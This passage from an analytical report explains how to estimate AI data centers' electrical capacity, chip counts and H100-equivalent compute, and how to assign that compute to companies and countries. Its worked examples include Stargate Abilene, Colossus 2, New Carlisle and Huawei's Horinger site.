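Since these records fail in different ways, analysts can learn a lot by comparing them. Epoch AI has six sources on the power of the Abilene site, including direct reports and its own models of cooling and chips. Their estimates of total facility power per building range from 139 to 190 MW (a 37% difference). Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. This is well below the middle of the range, so the choice depended on judging the sources and not just averaging them.

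Anyone can repeat part of this comparison with public figures. The table converts each figure to total facility power per building, multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 where the original appears to be IT power.

| Evidence | Calculation | Result per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's planned capacity for the campus | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| The two substations that Mortenson built | (200 + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
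| Crusoe's capacity for the first phase | 206 MW ÷ 2 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Oracle's figure for six buildings, via Epoch AI | 618 MW ÷ 6 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| The on-site gas plant, from Crusoe | 350 MW ÷ 8 | 44 MW |

The gas plant result is the outlier, as expected if the plant is mainly for backup. The other results are within about 4% of each other, but they are not independent measurements, because Crusoe, Oracle and Mortenson were all working on the same campus and may well have used the same design figures. Their agreement mainly shows how much power the companies designed the buildings to draw.

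Oracle's figure is also evidence that the companies meant IT power rather than total facility power. On an earnings call on September 10, 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk said the six buildings represented 618 MW and 75% of total capacity, which implies 824 MW for the full campus. That makes sense as IT power at a campus with 1.2 GW of planned capacity, but it would be oddly low as total facility power.

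After this disclosure, Epoch AI cut its projection for the full campus from 843 to 824 MW. It had apparently given the later buildings slightly more power because their chillers were larger, which it interpreted in its notes as a sign of more power per server. The extra cooling may have been just a safety margin. The correction was only about 2%, but this is weak evidence of the cooling model's accuracy because Epoch AI already had Crusoe's figure for the first phase.

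### Capacity and consumption

All of these estimates are for the maximum power a site can draw. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of that. Abilene's 824 MW of IT power implies about 1,150 MW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Its average draw would then be roughly 690 to 920 MW, or 6 to 8 terawatt-hours over a year.

Besides idle chips and maintenance, part of the gap comes from new buildings, which take time to fill. Oracle began delivering racks to the first Abilene building in June 2025, but Epoch AI didn't consider it fully operational until late September. During those months, an estimate based on the chillers visible from outside would have been much higher than the building's actual load.

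An analyst with a meter reading has to work backward from average power draw to capacity. A typical site that averages 70 MW probably has between 88 and 117 MW of capacity. If the reading is much lower than expected, the chips may be idle or may not have arrived, or the analyst may have overestimated the site's capacity. The analyst can't tell which from the reading alone.

### Measuring a gas plant from space

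*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (August 2026) detected pollution from Colossus 2's gas plant and tracked the plant's activity over time. The researchers measured nitrogen oxides from the plant's turbines with NASA's TEMPO instrument, at a resolution of 2 by 4.5 km.

They first compared April to July 2025, before the plant started, with the same months of 2026. Average nitrogen dioxide within 10 km rose by 50%. Another gas plant stands about 1.5 km away, but its chimney monitors measured only about 20 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour in both periods. The wind was slightly weaker in 2026, but not enough to explain the increase.

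To estimate how much the plant emitted, the researchers averaged the hourly data over two-week periods. They discarded scenes with clouds or light winds, then rotated the rest so that the wind always blew in the same direction, which makes a faint plume easier to see. They subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived and calculated how much nitrogen dioxide the wind carried across the plume at different distances.

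They also tried the method on seven American power plants that measure their own emissions. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers scaled up their Colossus 2 results accordingly. They first detected a plume in December 2025, at about 530 kg per hour, with a standard error of 220. After February 2026 the average was 870 kg per hour, with a standard error of 165.

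This was about 19 times the 47 kg per hour expected under the plant's March 2026 permit, which covers 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. Delays in installing those turbines had left the site dependent on temporary ones. By late July, only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had pollution controls.

The timing of the emissions is more useful for estimating power than their amount. Emissions rose later than installed turbine capacity, which suggests that part of the fleet was idle for a while. The researchers also calculated that turbines without controls emit 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, but they divided emissions by installed capacity instead of by the electricity generated. This assumes that the turbines ran at full capacity, so an analyst can't use the figure to work out how much power the plant generated. If the turbines ran at 60% of capacity, the true figure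 would be about 1.55 grams.

The method also works only if the plant pollutes heavily. At the emission rate expected under the permit, the plume would have been undetectable. If SpaceXAI replaces the temporary turbines with cleaner ones, the plume could disappear even as the data center uses more power.

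## Converting electrical capacity into chips and computing power

An analyst can estimate the number of chips by dividing the estimated IT power by the power needed per chip. The per-chip figure includes the chip's own draw plus a share of the power used by the server's ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and by switches and other equipment elsewhere in the building.

Epoch AI handles these extras with two ratios. The server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its AI chips alone. The IT overhead is the data center's IT power divided by the power of all its AI servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for every chip type, based on expert advice and the reference design for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. If a company has disclosed its chips, the analyst can work out the power:

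IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

More often the analyst knows the power and wants the chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' servers, it uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads, also based on the GB200 NVL72. With this factor, a chip rated at 1,000 W would need 1,740 W of IT power.

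The last step multiplies the number of chips by their peak 8-bit speed and divides by the speed of one H100:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

### A 100 MW example

The data sheet from NVIDIA (2026) rates each AI chip in the GB200 NVL72 at up to 1,200 W and, after a correction explained below, 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. A data center with 100 MW of IT power would then hold:

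100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 47,900 chips

47,900 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 121,000 H100e

A site with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 665 racks, with each chip counting as 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's 80% error range for IT power is a factor of 1.4 either way, which corresponds to between 86,000 and 169,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If the 100 MW were total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would have about 86,000 H100e.

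SpaceX's S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, provided a rare chance to check the power per chip. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", or 1,909 W per chip. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the servers alone, so it multiplies by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. The 1.74 factor would have given 230 MW, which is 4% lower.

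Epoch AI used the same method for the whole site in June 2026. The clusters in the filing add up to about 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW. These figures agree fairly well, but the filing described the last 220,000 chips as a future expansion, and Epoch AI inferred from the cooling and power equipment that SpaceX had installed them on time.

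SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 1.87 kW per chip, which is lower than the 2.09 kW from Epoch AI's factor even though it includes a share of the cooling and Epoch AI's doesn't. SemiAnalysis may be describing typical rather than peak power, but using its figure would raise the chip count for 100 MW by at least a tenth. A company short of electricity could also run more chips at a lower power setting, since Nvidia describes 1,200 W as a configurable maximum.

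### Mistakes in counting chips

Nvidia's headline speeds usually assume sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in its calculations. Most AI work doesn't use sparsity, so the analyst has to halve the figure. This is easy to get wrong with the GB200 NVL72, because Nvidia's specifications list 720 petaflops (720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) both as the rack's 4-bit speed without sparsity and as its 8-bit speed with sparsity. The rack's 8-bit speed without sparsity is 360 petaflops, or about 182 H100e.

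Analysts can also miscount chips because of the name GB200. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" that combines one ordinary processor with two AI chips, called B200 GPUs. A GB200 NVL72 rack has 36 superchips and 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, a published number of "GB200 NVL72 chips" is usually a count of individual GPUs. An analyst who took it for a count of superchips would double the estimate of computing power, and one who also forgot about sparsity would quadruple it.

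A cluster's server power can help show whether "processors" means GPUs or superchips. If SpaceX's 110,000 processors were superchips, the first cluster would have 220,000 GPUs with about 955 W of server power each. A GPU alone can draw more than that, so SpaceX almost certainly meant GPUs.

The type of 8-bit number also matters. NVIDIA lists the newer GB300 NVL72 rack at 720 petaflops for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which AI training mostly uses, but at only 24 for 8-bit integers. An analyst who used the integer figure would underestimate a GB300 site's computing power by a factor of about 30.

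### Inferring the chip type

When Epoch AI infers a site's chip type from its owner's purchases, it assumes that chips begin operating one quarter after they are sold. It would assume that a Google site that began operating in the first quarter of 2026 uses a mix of TPU v6e and TPU v7, two of Google's own AI chips. It would assume Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025.

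Using purchase estimates to infer which chips a data center holds can be circular, because some of those estimates are based on data centers. Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's sites, and its figures for Amazon's chips partly depend on its analysis of Amazon's sites. Epoch AI says it infers chip types using only the parts of its ownership data that are independent of its data center analysis.

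The assumed lag matters most when an owner is switching to a new generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s on 278 MW at the Memphis data center in February 2025, or 719 H100e per megawatt. In July the company added 30,000 B200s, which raised the site's estimate by 76,000 H100e and 62 MW, or about 1,230 H100e per megawatt. For a building that opened around the time of such a switch, guessing the wrong generation would change the compute estimate by about 70%.

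Compute is harder to estimate at Chinese sites because one building may contain both Chinese and American chips from several generations. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimate for Huawei's data center at Wuhu. Epoch AI had previously assumed that the site held about 101,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. In the new estimate, it replaced most of them with a mixture that includes 84,000 H20s, which Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with American export limits. The estimated number of chips rose to 173,000, but estimated compute fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. The power estimate barely changed (from 199 to 197 MW), so nearly all of the 45% drop in compute came from the change in assumed chips.

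Projections depend even more on the assumed chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for the QTS site in Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e. On the same day, it replaced some of the planned Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation, with 202,000 older B300s in its projection and listed Meta as the speculative owner.

A site's chips can also come from a different supplier than its owner or landlord usually uses. The Anthropic site at Lake Mariner isn't one of Google's own campuses, but it has an estimated 126,000 Google TPU v7 chips on 210 MW. An estimate that assumed Nvidia's GB200 generation would be about 254,000 H100e instead of Epoch AI's 293,000.

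### Compute per megawatt

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026. Dividing compute by IT power shows how much the chips matter.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293 | 1,395 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B300 | 824 | 1,019 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112 | 1,175 |
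| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 | 276 | 812 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818 | 789 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81 | 476 |

New Carlisle ranked first in the world by power but third by compute. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia ranked fifth by power, at 473 MW, but was not in Epoch AI's top five by compute. Epoch AI later raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 MW, which put it first on both lists, but its compute per megawatt hardly changed.

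The 5% gap between Abilene and Colossus 2 probably has little to do with their hardware. Both use the same generations of Nvidia chips, but Epoch AI estimated the power per chip from different company disclosures. The gap between either site and New Carlisle is much too large to be explained by a difference in disclosures.

Amazon's statements help explain New Carlisle's position. In October 2025, the head of its cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) matches these chips to the site's first seven buildings, which have an estimated 300,000 H100e on 398 MW. Each chip therefore provides about 0.6 H100e for roughly 800 W of IT power. A GB200-generation chip needs about 2.6 times as much power but does four times as much 8-bit arithmetic.

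Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle are less consistent for the newest buildings. The first 16 average 754 H100e per megawatt, but the last two added 132,000 H100e on 127 MW, or 1,039 per megawatt. That is close to the 1,045 that Epoch AI projects for 14 later buildings with Trainium3, Amazon's next chip. Epoch AI may have already assumed Trainium3 for the last two buildings, although it names only Trainium2 as the hardware on the site. If those buildings hold Trainium2, the total for New Carlisle is about 36,000 H100e too high.

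Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power as Horinger but nearly 14 times as much compute, mainly because its chips are more efficient. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) list the Ascend 910C as performing about half as many 16-bit operations per joule as the B200. The rest of the gap comes from the equipment around the chips. Epoch AI's estimate implies about 1,500 W of IT power for each Huawei chip, more than twice the chip's 700 W rating. Some of the extra power may go to the network equipment Huawei uses to connect large numbers of weaker chips.

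### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers that Epoch AI has found in China. It shows how many assumptions an estimate can need when the owner discloses little.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses rooftop cooling as the main clue to which buildings on the campus held AI chips, because all three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings. The West and South zones have dense rows of cooling towers. One building in the North zone has only three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor has no visible cooling.

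Epoch AI excluded the North zone because its cooling seemed insufficient for AI servers, which produce far more heat in the same space than ordinary ones. The cooling had not changed for at least six months, so the zone was probably not just waiting for more equipment. Huawei's documents also mention that the campus has servers the company designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports the idea that much of the site is for AI.

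By February 2025, Building 1 in the West zone was structurally complete. Building 4 in the South zone looked nearly complete, missing only some cooling towers. Epoch AI dates Building 1's operation to June 11, 2025, based on an image showing colored smears from moving fans. It estimated the building's power capacity at 42 MW and its computing capacity at 19,000 H100e.

Building 4 took much longer than its appearance had suggested. In March 2026, water vapor seemed to be rising from Building 1's towers but not from those of the newer Building 4, where a crane still stood. Moving fans and parked cars appeared at Building 4 on May 12, 2026, about 15 months after its structure had looked nearly complete. In August, fans were also moving at Building 5, which brought the site to 170 MW.

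In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) infer which chips the site uses from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming a four-month lag between sale and operation. By this method, Building 1 has a mix of Ascend 910C and older 910B chips, and the other buildings have only 910Cs. They estimate that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are operational, which is equivalent to about 81,000 H100e in total, with each 910C counted as 0.76 H100e.

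As a check, Cottier and Bye compared this number with the 907,000 910Cs they estimate Huawei had sold by March 2026. Horinger would have used about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the company's biggest sites. But the check is weak, because half or double the number of chips would also fit within total sales.

The least certain assumption may be how full the buildings are. The cooling model gives 286 MW of IT power for Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 together, but Epoch AI puts the total at 216 MW once Building 2 opens. This figure is lower because Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the rack space in Huawei's buildings is occupied, the rate reported for the wider district around the campus, the Horinger New Area.

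A district-wide average is weak evidence about particular AI buildings. The three operating buildings would have about 107,000 H100e if full and about 53,000 at half occupancy. Adjusting for occupancy also makes Horinger's power figure less comparable with others, because the figure then covers only the racks thought to be in use. At full occupancy, the operating buildings would have about 224 MW. Compute per megawatt stays the same, because the adjustment reduces compute and power by the same proportion.

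Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger's current total. This range is wide enough to change its rank among Chinese sites, but Colossus 2 would still have about eight times as much compute as Horinger if the highest figure were right.

Estimates for future buildings require further assumptions, such as how long it takes to install servers. Local officials announced a completion filing for Building 2 around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allows three months after that for installing servers and expects the building to start operating on December 22, raising the site's computing capacity to 104,000 H100e.

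Building 6 was still under construction in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028, based partly on the roughly two years that earlier Horinger buildings took from the start of shell construction and partly on an estimated 550 days for a similar building at Wuhu. The building can reportedly support 100,000 AI chips from Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT version and applies the same 76% occupancy, which gives about 76,000 chips. These would bring the site's total to 141,000 H100e and 351 MW.

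Building 6 would add only about 270 H100e per megawatt, well below the current average of 476, even though its chips are newer. Measured by peak 8-bit speed, a 950DT equals about 0.5 H100e, less than a 910C. One report suggests Horinger could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI treats that as unconfirmed and leaves it out of the projection.

### What peak 8-bit speed leaves out

One of the main problems with H100e is that it ignores memory, as the 950DT shows. Chips have to fetch data before they can calculate with it, and memory bandwidth limits how quickly they can fetch it. According to Epoch AI, the 950DT can move 4 terabytes per second, while Blablová and Rahman list 3.2 for the 910C. So the newer chip has more bandwidth, even though it is slower at arithmetic.

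Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth matters more depends on the task. When a model processes a user's prompt, it can handle many words at once, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. When it writes an answer, it produces a little text at a time and has to read its stored parameters repeatedly, so bandwidth matters more. Huawei designed the 950PR chip, which has less bandwidth than the 950DT, for processing prompts.

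Ranking sites by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic capacity can change their order. Colossus 1, an older American site, had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, more than the 81,000 that Horinger, a Chinese site, has now. If all of Colossus 1's chips were H100s, their combined memory bandwidth was about 330,000 terabytes per second, compared with about 349,000 for Horinger's chips. Horinger may therefore be slightly better at generating answers than Colossus 1 was then. Colossus 2 is about 14 times as large as Horinger in H100e, but only about ten times as large in memory bandwidth.

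The comparison can also change with lower-precision arithmetic. Companies increasingly run finished models with 4-bit numbers. A GB300 rack is 50% faster than a GB200 rack at 4-bit work without sparsity, but the two have the same 8-bit speed, so H100e doesn't reflect the newer chips' 4-bit advantage.

Networking matters because large models run on many chips at once. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips so closely that they can work almost as one. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips across 16 racks, but Blablová and Rahman report that its links have less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Using more chips can partly make up for weaker ones, as long as they don't spend too much time waiting for data from each other.

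Performance in use can differ greatly from peak speed, as Nvidia's own projections show. A GB200-generation chip counts as 2.5 H100s by 8-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia projects that it will train models about four times faster than an H100 and generate answers from one very large model up to 30 times faster. Nvidia presumably chose conditions that favor its new system, including a strict limit on the delay between words. Still, slow connections between groups of H100s can leave much of their arithmetic capacity unused when they run such a model, and H100e does not account for that loss.

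Software can also reduce a chip's useful speed. Developers often describe CANN, Huawei's programming system, as unstable and poorly documented, while Nvidia's CUDA has had many more years of development. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. Using 60% instead of 76% would reduce Horinger's estimate to about 64,000 H100e.

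That correction may be too large. Blablová and Rahman convert the 60% into operations per second using the H100's theoretical peak, but the H100 reached only 70–75% of that peak in other tests. If DeepSeek also used the theoretical peak for its comparison, the 910C would achieve about 80% of an H100's performance in practice, and Horinger's estimate would need no reduction.

Many of these problems largely cancel out when the sites being compared use the same chips, and they matter most when sites have different chips but similar totals. New Carlisle, for example, has only 6% more H100e than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which probably uses Nvidia chips. A modest difference in software or networking could reverse their ranking. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100e to compare different generations of chips but cautions that counting operations alone gives an incomplete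 comparison.

Two sites with identical chips may do very different amounts of work, because one owner may keep its chips busy while another has many waiting for data, repairs or customers. SemiAnalysis measures delivered speed on real models and publishes a range of results for each chip, because speed depends on the model, the software and how quickly users need a reply. These tests can improve comparisons between chip types, but they don't measure how heavily a particular owner uses its chips.

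## Assigning capacity to companies and countries

After estimating a site's compute, an analyst has to decide whose total it belongs in. Several parties can claim to hold the same chips, including the developer, the chip owner, the user and sometimes a separate landowner or operator. The host country has legal power over the site, and the chip owner's home country has it over the company.

| Role | Stargate Abilene | New Carlisle | DayOne Nusajaya |
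|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Crusoe | Amazon | DayOne |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Amazon | Not identified |
| User | OpenAI | Anthropic | Not identified |
| Host country | United States | United States | Malaysia |
| Chip owner's home country | United States | United States | Unknown |

An estimate of who owns chips should assign Abilene's roughly one million H100e to Oracle, while an estimate of who can train a model on them should assign them to OpenAI. New Carlisle is simpler because Amazon fills every company role in the table except user.

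The DayOne sites in Malaysia are much harder to assign. Epoch AI lists two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas. In its summary of the five largest sites by power, it names a chip owner for every site except Nusajaya. Malaysia hosts the chips, but they could belong to a company from a second country that rents them to a company from a third. Malaysia would therefore be assigned the whole site if capacity were counted by location, but might be assigned none of it if capacity were counted by ownership.

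The choice of role, such as owner or user, can matter more than any error in the estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total. OpenAI rents almost all the capacity it uses, so it would barely appear in a ranking of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks AI developers by use, and OpenAI comes first with 1.74 million H100e, ahead of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, with 1.58 million. Most of Google's other chips serve its cloud customers or products such as search and advertising.

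A data center's users can change while its owner stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The amount of compute SpaceX owned didn't change, but a large block of it passed from SpaceX's own AI developers to a competitor.

Ownership can be unclear when a data center has several owners. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will have joint owners. Epoch AI assigns such sites to the technology company because it wants to know who controls the compute. It advises against using its figures to value a company's assets.

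### Which records identify whom

The easiest records to get are mostly about the building. Property records, air permits and tax agreements (such as the one for Crusoe's Goodnight site) name the landowner, the facility owner or the developer. If the chip owner is a tenant, these documents can be accurate and complete without mentioning it. Oracle is often such a tenant. It told investors that the vast majority of its capital spending goes on computing equipment, because it leases its data centers.

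Securities filings are better evidence about chips, although they usually give company totals, not figures for each site. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reported in its IPO filing that it had 250,000 AI chips and 360 MW of power at the end of 2024. Few other chip owners disclose both numbers.

Building design can also identify an owner, as when Epoch AI matched the long buildings in Mississippi to Amazon's in Indiana. The design is good evidence that Amazon owns the Mississippi buildings. It is less certain that the chips inside are Amazon's own Trainium model, though Amazon's usual practice makes this likely, and less certain still that Anthropic uses them. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI cites at least one industry analyst who assigns the Mississippi site to Anthropic, and considers it likely, though not obvious, that Anthropic is the only user.

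Records about a particular data center contain the least information about its users. Rental agreements for individual data centers are often secret, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so the evidence tends to be a press report or a company's own announcement. Nvidia gives some indication of one tenant's size in its annual report, where it says that cloud rentals by "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue. Nvidia does not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

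### Adding up the sites

To calculate a company's total, the analyst chooses a role and a date, then adds up the capacity of the sites where the company has that role. The total should include only chips in operation on that date, so Colossus 1 doesn't belong in Anthropic's figure for the end of 2025.

The main danger at this stage is counting the same chips twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts a cluster only under its operator, not its tenant. Without such a rule, the same chips can be listed under a smaller cloud company, Microsoft and Microsoft's customer, since Microsoft acquires some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. A table of owners and a table of users can each be correct, but adding Oracle's total from the first to OpenAI's from the second would count the Abilene data center twice.

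A dataset can also count one machine twice when two announcements describe it. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues collected 825 entries and analyzed 470. They removed 92 possible duplicates, generally marking an entry as one if they saw more than a 25% chance that it repeated another. They also removed 113 systems that were still planned and 36 that were or might be spread over several campuses. Chinese sources were particularly hard to use because some report one figure for a whole computing zone with several data centers.

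If the site estimates are right, the combined capacity of known sites is a minimum for the total. An analyst can account for unseen sites by dividing that sum by the estimated share of capacity that the known sites cover, or by finding an independent figure for the whole company and treating the difference as unseen. The Anthropic example below shows why the second method is usually better for a company.

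### Chip sales as a separate count

Chip sales can be used to estimate total capacity without locating any data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with reported revenue, divides it among chip models using the company's comments on its product mix, and then uses chip prices to convert the revenue into chip counts.

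Dividing those chips among buyers takes more guesswork. Nvidia doesn't name its customers' shares, but it said several times in 2024 and 2025 that large cloud companies made up about half of its data center revenue. Analysts estimated that Microsoft alone accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which Epoch AI converts to about 21% of data center revenue. It then has to allow for discounts. If big buyers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, they get more chips per dollar than the average price implies, by a factor of:

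(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *h* is one half and *d* is between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, a small correction compared with the uncertainty about the shares.

A company's capital spending can show that an estimate of its share of a chipmaker's sales is out of date. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's capital spending even though Meta was rapidly expanding its AI work. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. The reasoning is sensible, but the new figure rests on judgment and could easily be off by a point or two.

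Sales data and site data can be checked against each other. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025 and that Abilene had about 250,000 H100e installed by September. That is about half of Oracle's purchases, a plausible share for its largest project. This check catches only large errors, because an estimate of 600,000 at Abilene would have failed it, but 150,000 or 350,000 would probably have passed.

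CoreWeave publishes enough data for a closer check. The growth in its fleet during 2024 implies 1,472 W of IT power per chip. Epoch AI's usual method for data centers gives 1,454 W for the same generation, about 1% less. For 2025, CoreWeave reported only its power, which Epoch AI used to estimate that the company had about 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of the year. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

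The comparison is worthless for xAI, whose ownership figure already comes from Epoch AI's estimates of the two Colossus sites.

Chips also appear in sales figures before they are in operation. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and installation can then take weeks or months more.

### Who owns the chips, and how many have no named owner

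Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Epoch AI assigns compute to the owner's home country and doesn't track where the chips are. American cloud companies often build abroad, so the 71% includes some compute outside the United States.

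*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, uses these data and reports that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips were traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million, or 17%, have other or unknown owners. The totals match Epoch AI's figures in H100e, so they are probably not counts of physical chips.

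Most of that remainder is probably not hidden, but Epoch AI lacks the information to divide it up. The remainder includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, national laboratories, and businesses that buy their own chips. Tesla alone disclosed 120,000 H100e in September 2025. Nvidia also attributes about 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support. Companies own most of these projects. The size of the remainder still matters to anyone trying to set a limit on undeclared compute.

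Smuggling makes the Chinese figure of 1.12 million H100e less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips totaling between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in violation of American export controls. Its median estimate for the Nvidia compute that Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. Adding the smuggled chips to the 1.12 million would raise China's share of the world total from under 6% to between 7% and 13%.

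None of these figures include compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules still allowed in early 2026. A Chinese developer could train a model on American-owned chips in a third country without adding to China's share, whether that share is measured by ownership or by location.

China's own statistics don't settle the question. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025, measured in 32-bit arithmetic, but nobody can convert that figure into H100e without knowing which chips it covers.

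### How much of the world the records cover

Coverage is a ratio:

Coverage = AI compute in the records ÷ all deployed AI compute

| Date | Dataset | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues' supercomputers | 10–20% |
| November 2025 | Epoch AI's data center database | 15% |
| December 3, 2026 | Epoch AI's data center database | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) |

The first row comes from a different series than the other two, because the supercomputer dataset was compiled mainly from announcements and the database from evidence about buildings. Still, the 13 sites in the database at its launch covered about as large a share of the world's compute as hundreds of supercomputers had eight months earlier, because the new sites were so much larger than the older machines.

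Epoch AI added more compute to its database than the rise from 15% to 46% suggests, because the world's stock was also growing. If that stock roughly tripled over the period, as it did during 2025, the compute in the database would have grown about ninefold.

The latest interval is wide because the ratio's numerator and denominator are both uncertain. The numerator includes the errors in power and chip type at every site. These errors partly cancel out across 96 sites, except where the same assumption affects many of them.

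The denominator is probably the larger problem, because it is based on chip sales and nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold are running. At the end of 2025, cumulative sales were about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A set of sites with 4 million H100e would then cover 20% of the chips sold, but 25% or 33% of those deployed. An extra month of delay changes the estimated coverage more when the stock is growing faster.

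At 46% coverage, an analyst can estimate the world total by multiplying the compute in the database by about 2.2. The ends of the interval give factors of 1.3 and 3.3, so the database alone can't establish whether the compute missing from it is a quarter of the recorded amount or more than twice that amount.

The data centers missing from Epoch AI's database also differ from those it lists. Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW may be missing. It accepts smaller sites outside the United States than inside, to improve the database's global balance. This helps users find foreign sites but makes the database a poor sample for calculating each country's share of capacity.

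### A total for Anthropic

Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is a good test of the method, because public evidence covers two of its main sites and little of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100e then and the Mississippi site about 200,000. If Anthropic was the only user of both, it had about 670,000 H100e at these two sites.

Dividing Anthropic's capacity in the database by 15%, the share of the world's AI compute that the database covers, would give 4.5 million H100e. That is more than a fifth of all the AI compute ever sold at the time, and nearly four times Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic. The method fails because the database focuses on very large sites and Anthropic had an unusually large share of its compute in them, so the database covered more of Anthropic's compute than 15%.

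Starting from Anthropic's total power gives a better estimate of the missing part. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Since this is a competitor's estimate, Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Trainium2 chips provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, so the two Amazon sites would account for about 889 MW. The rest of Anthropic's compute was mainly Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates provide about 977 H100e per megawatt.

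| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's total IT power | 1,000 MW | 1,400 MW | 1,900 MW |
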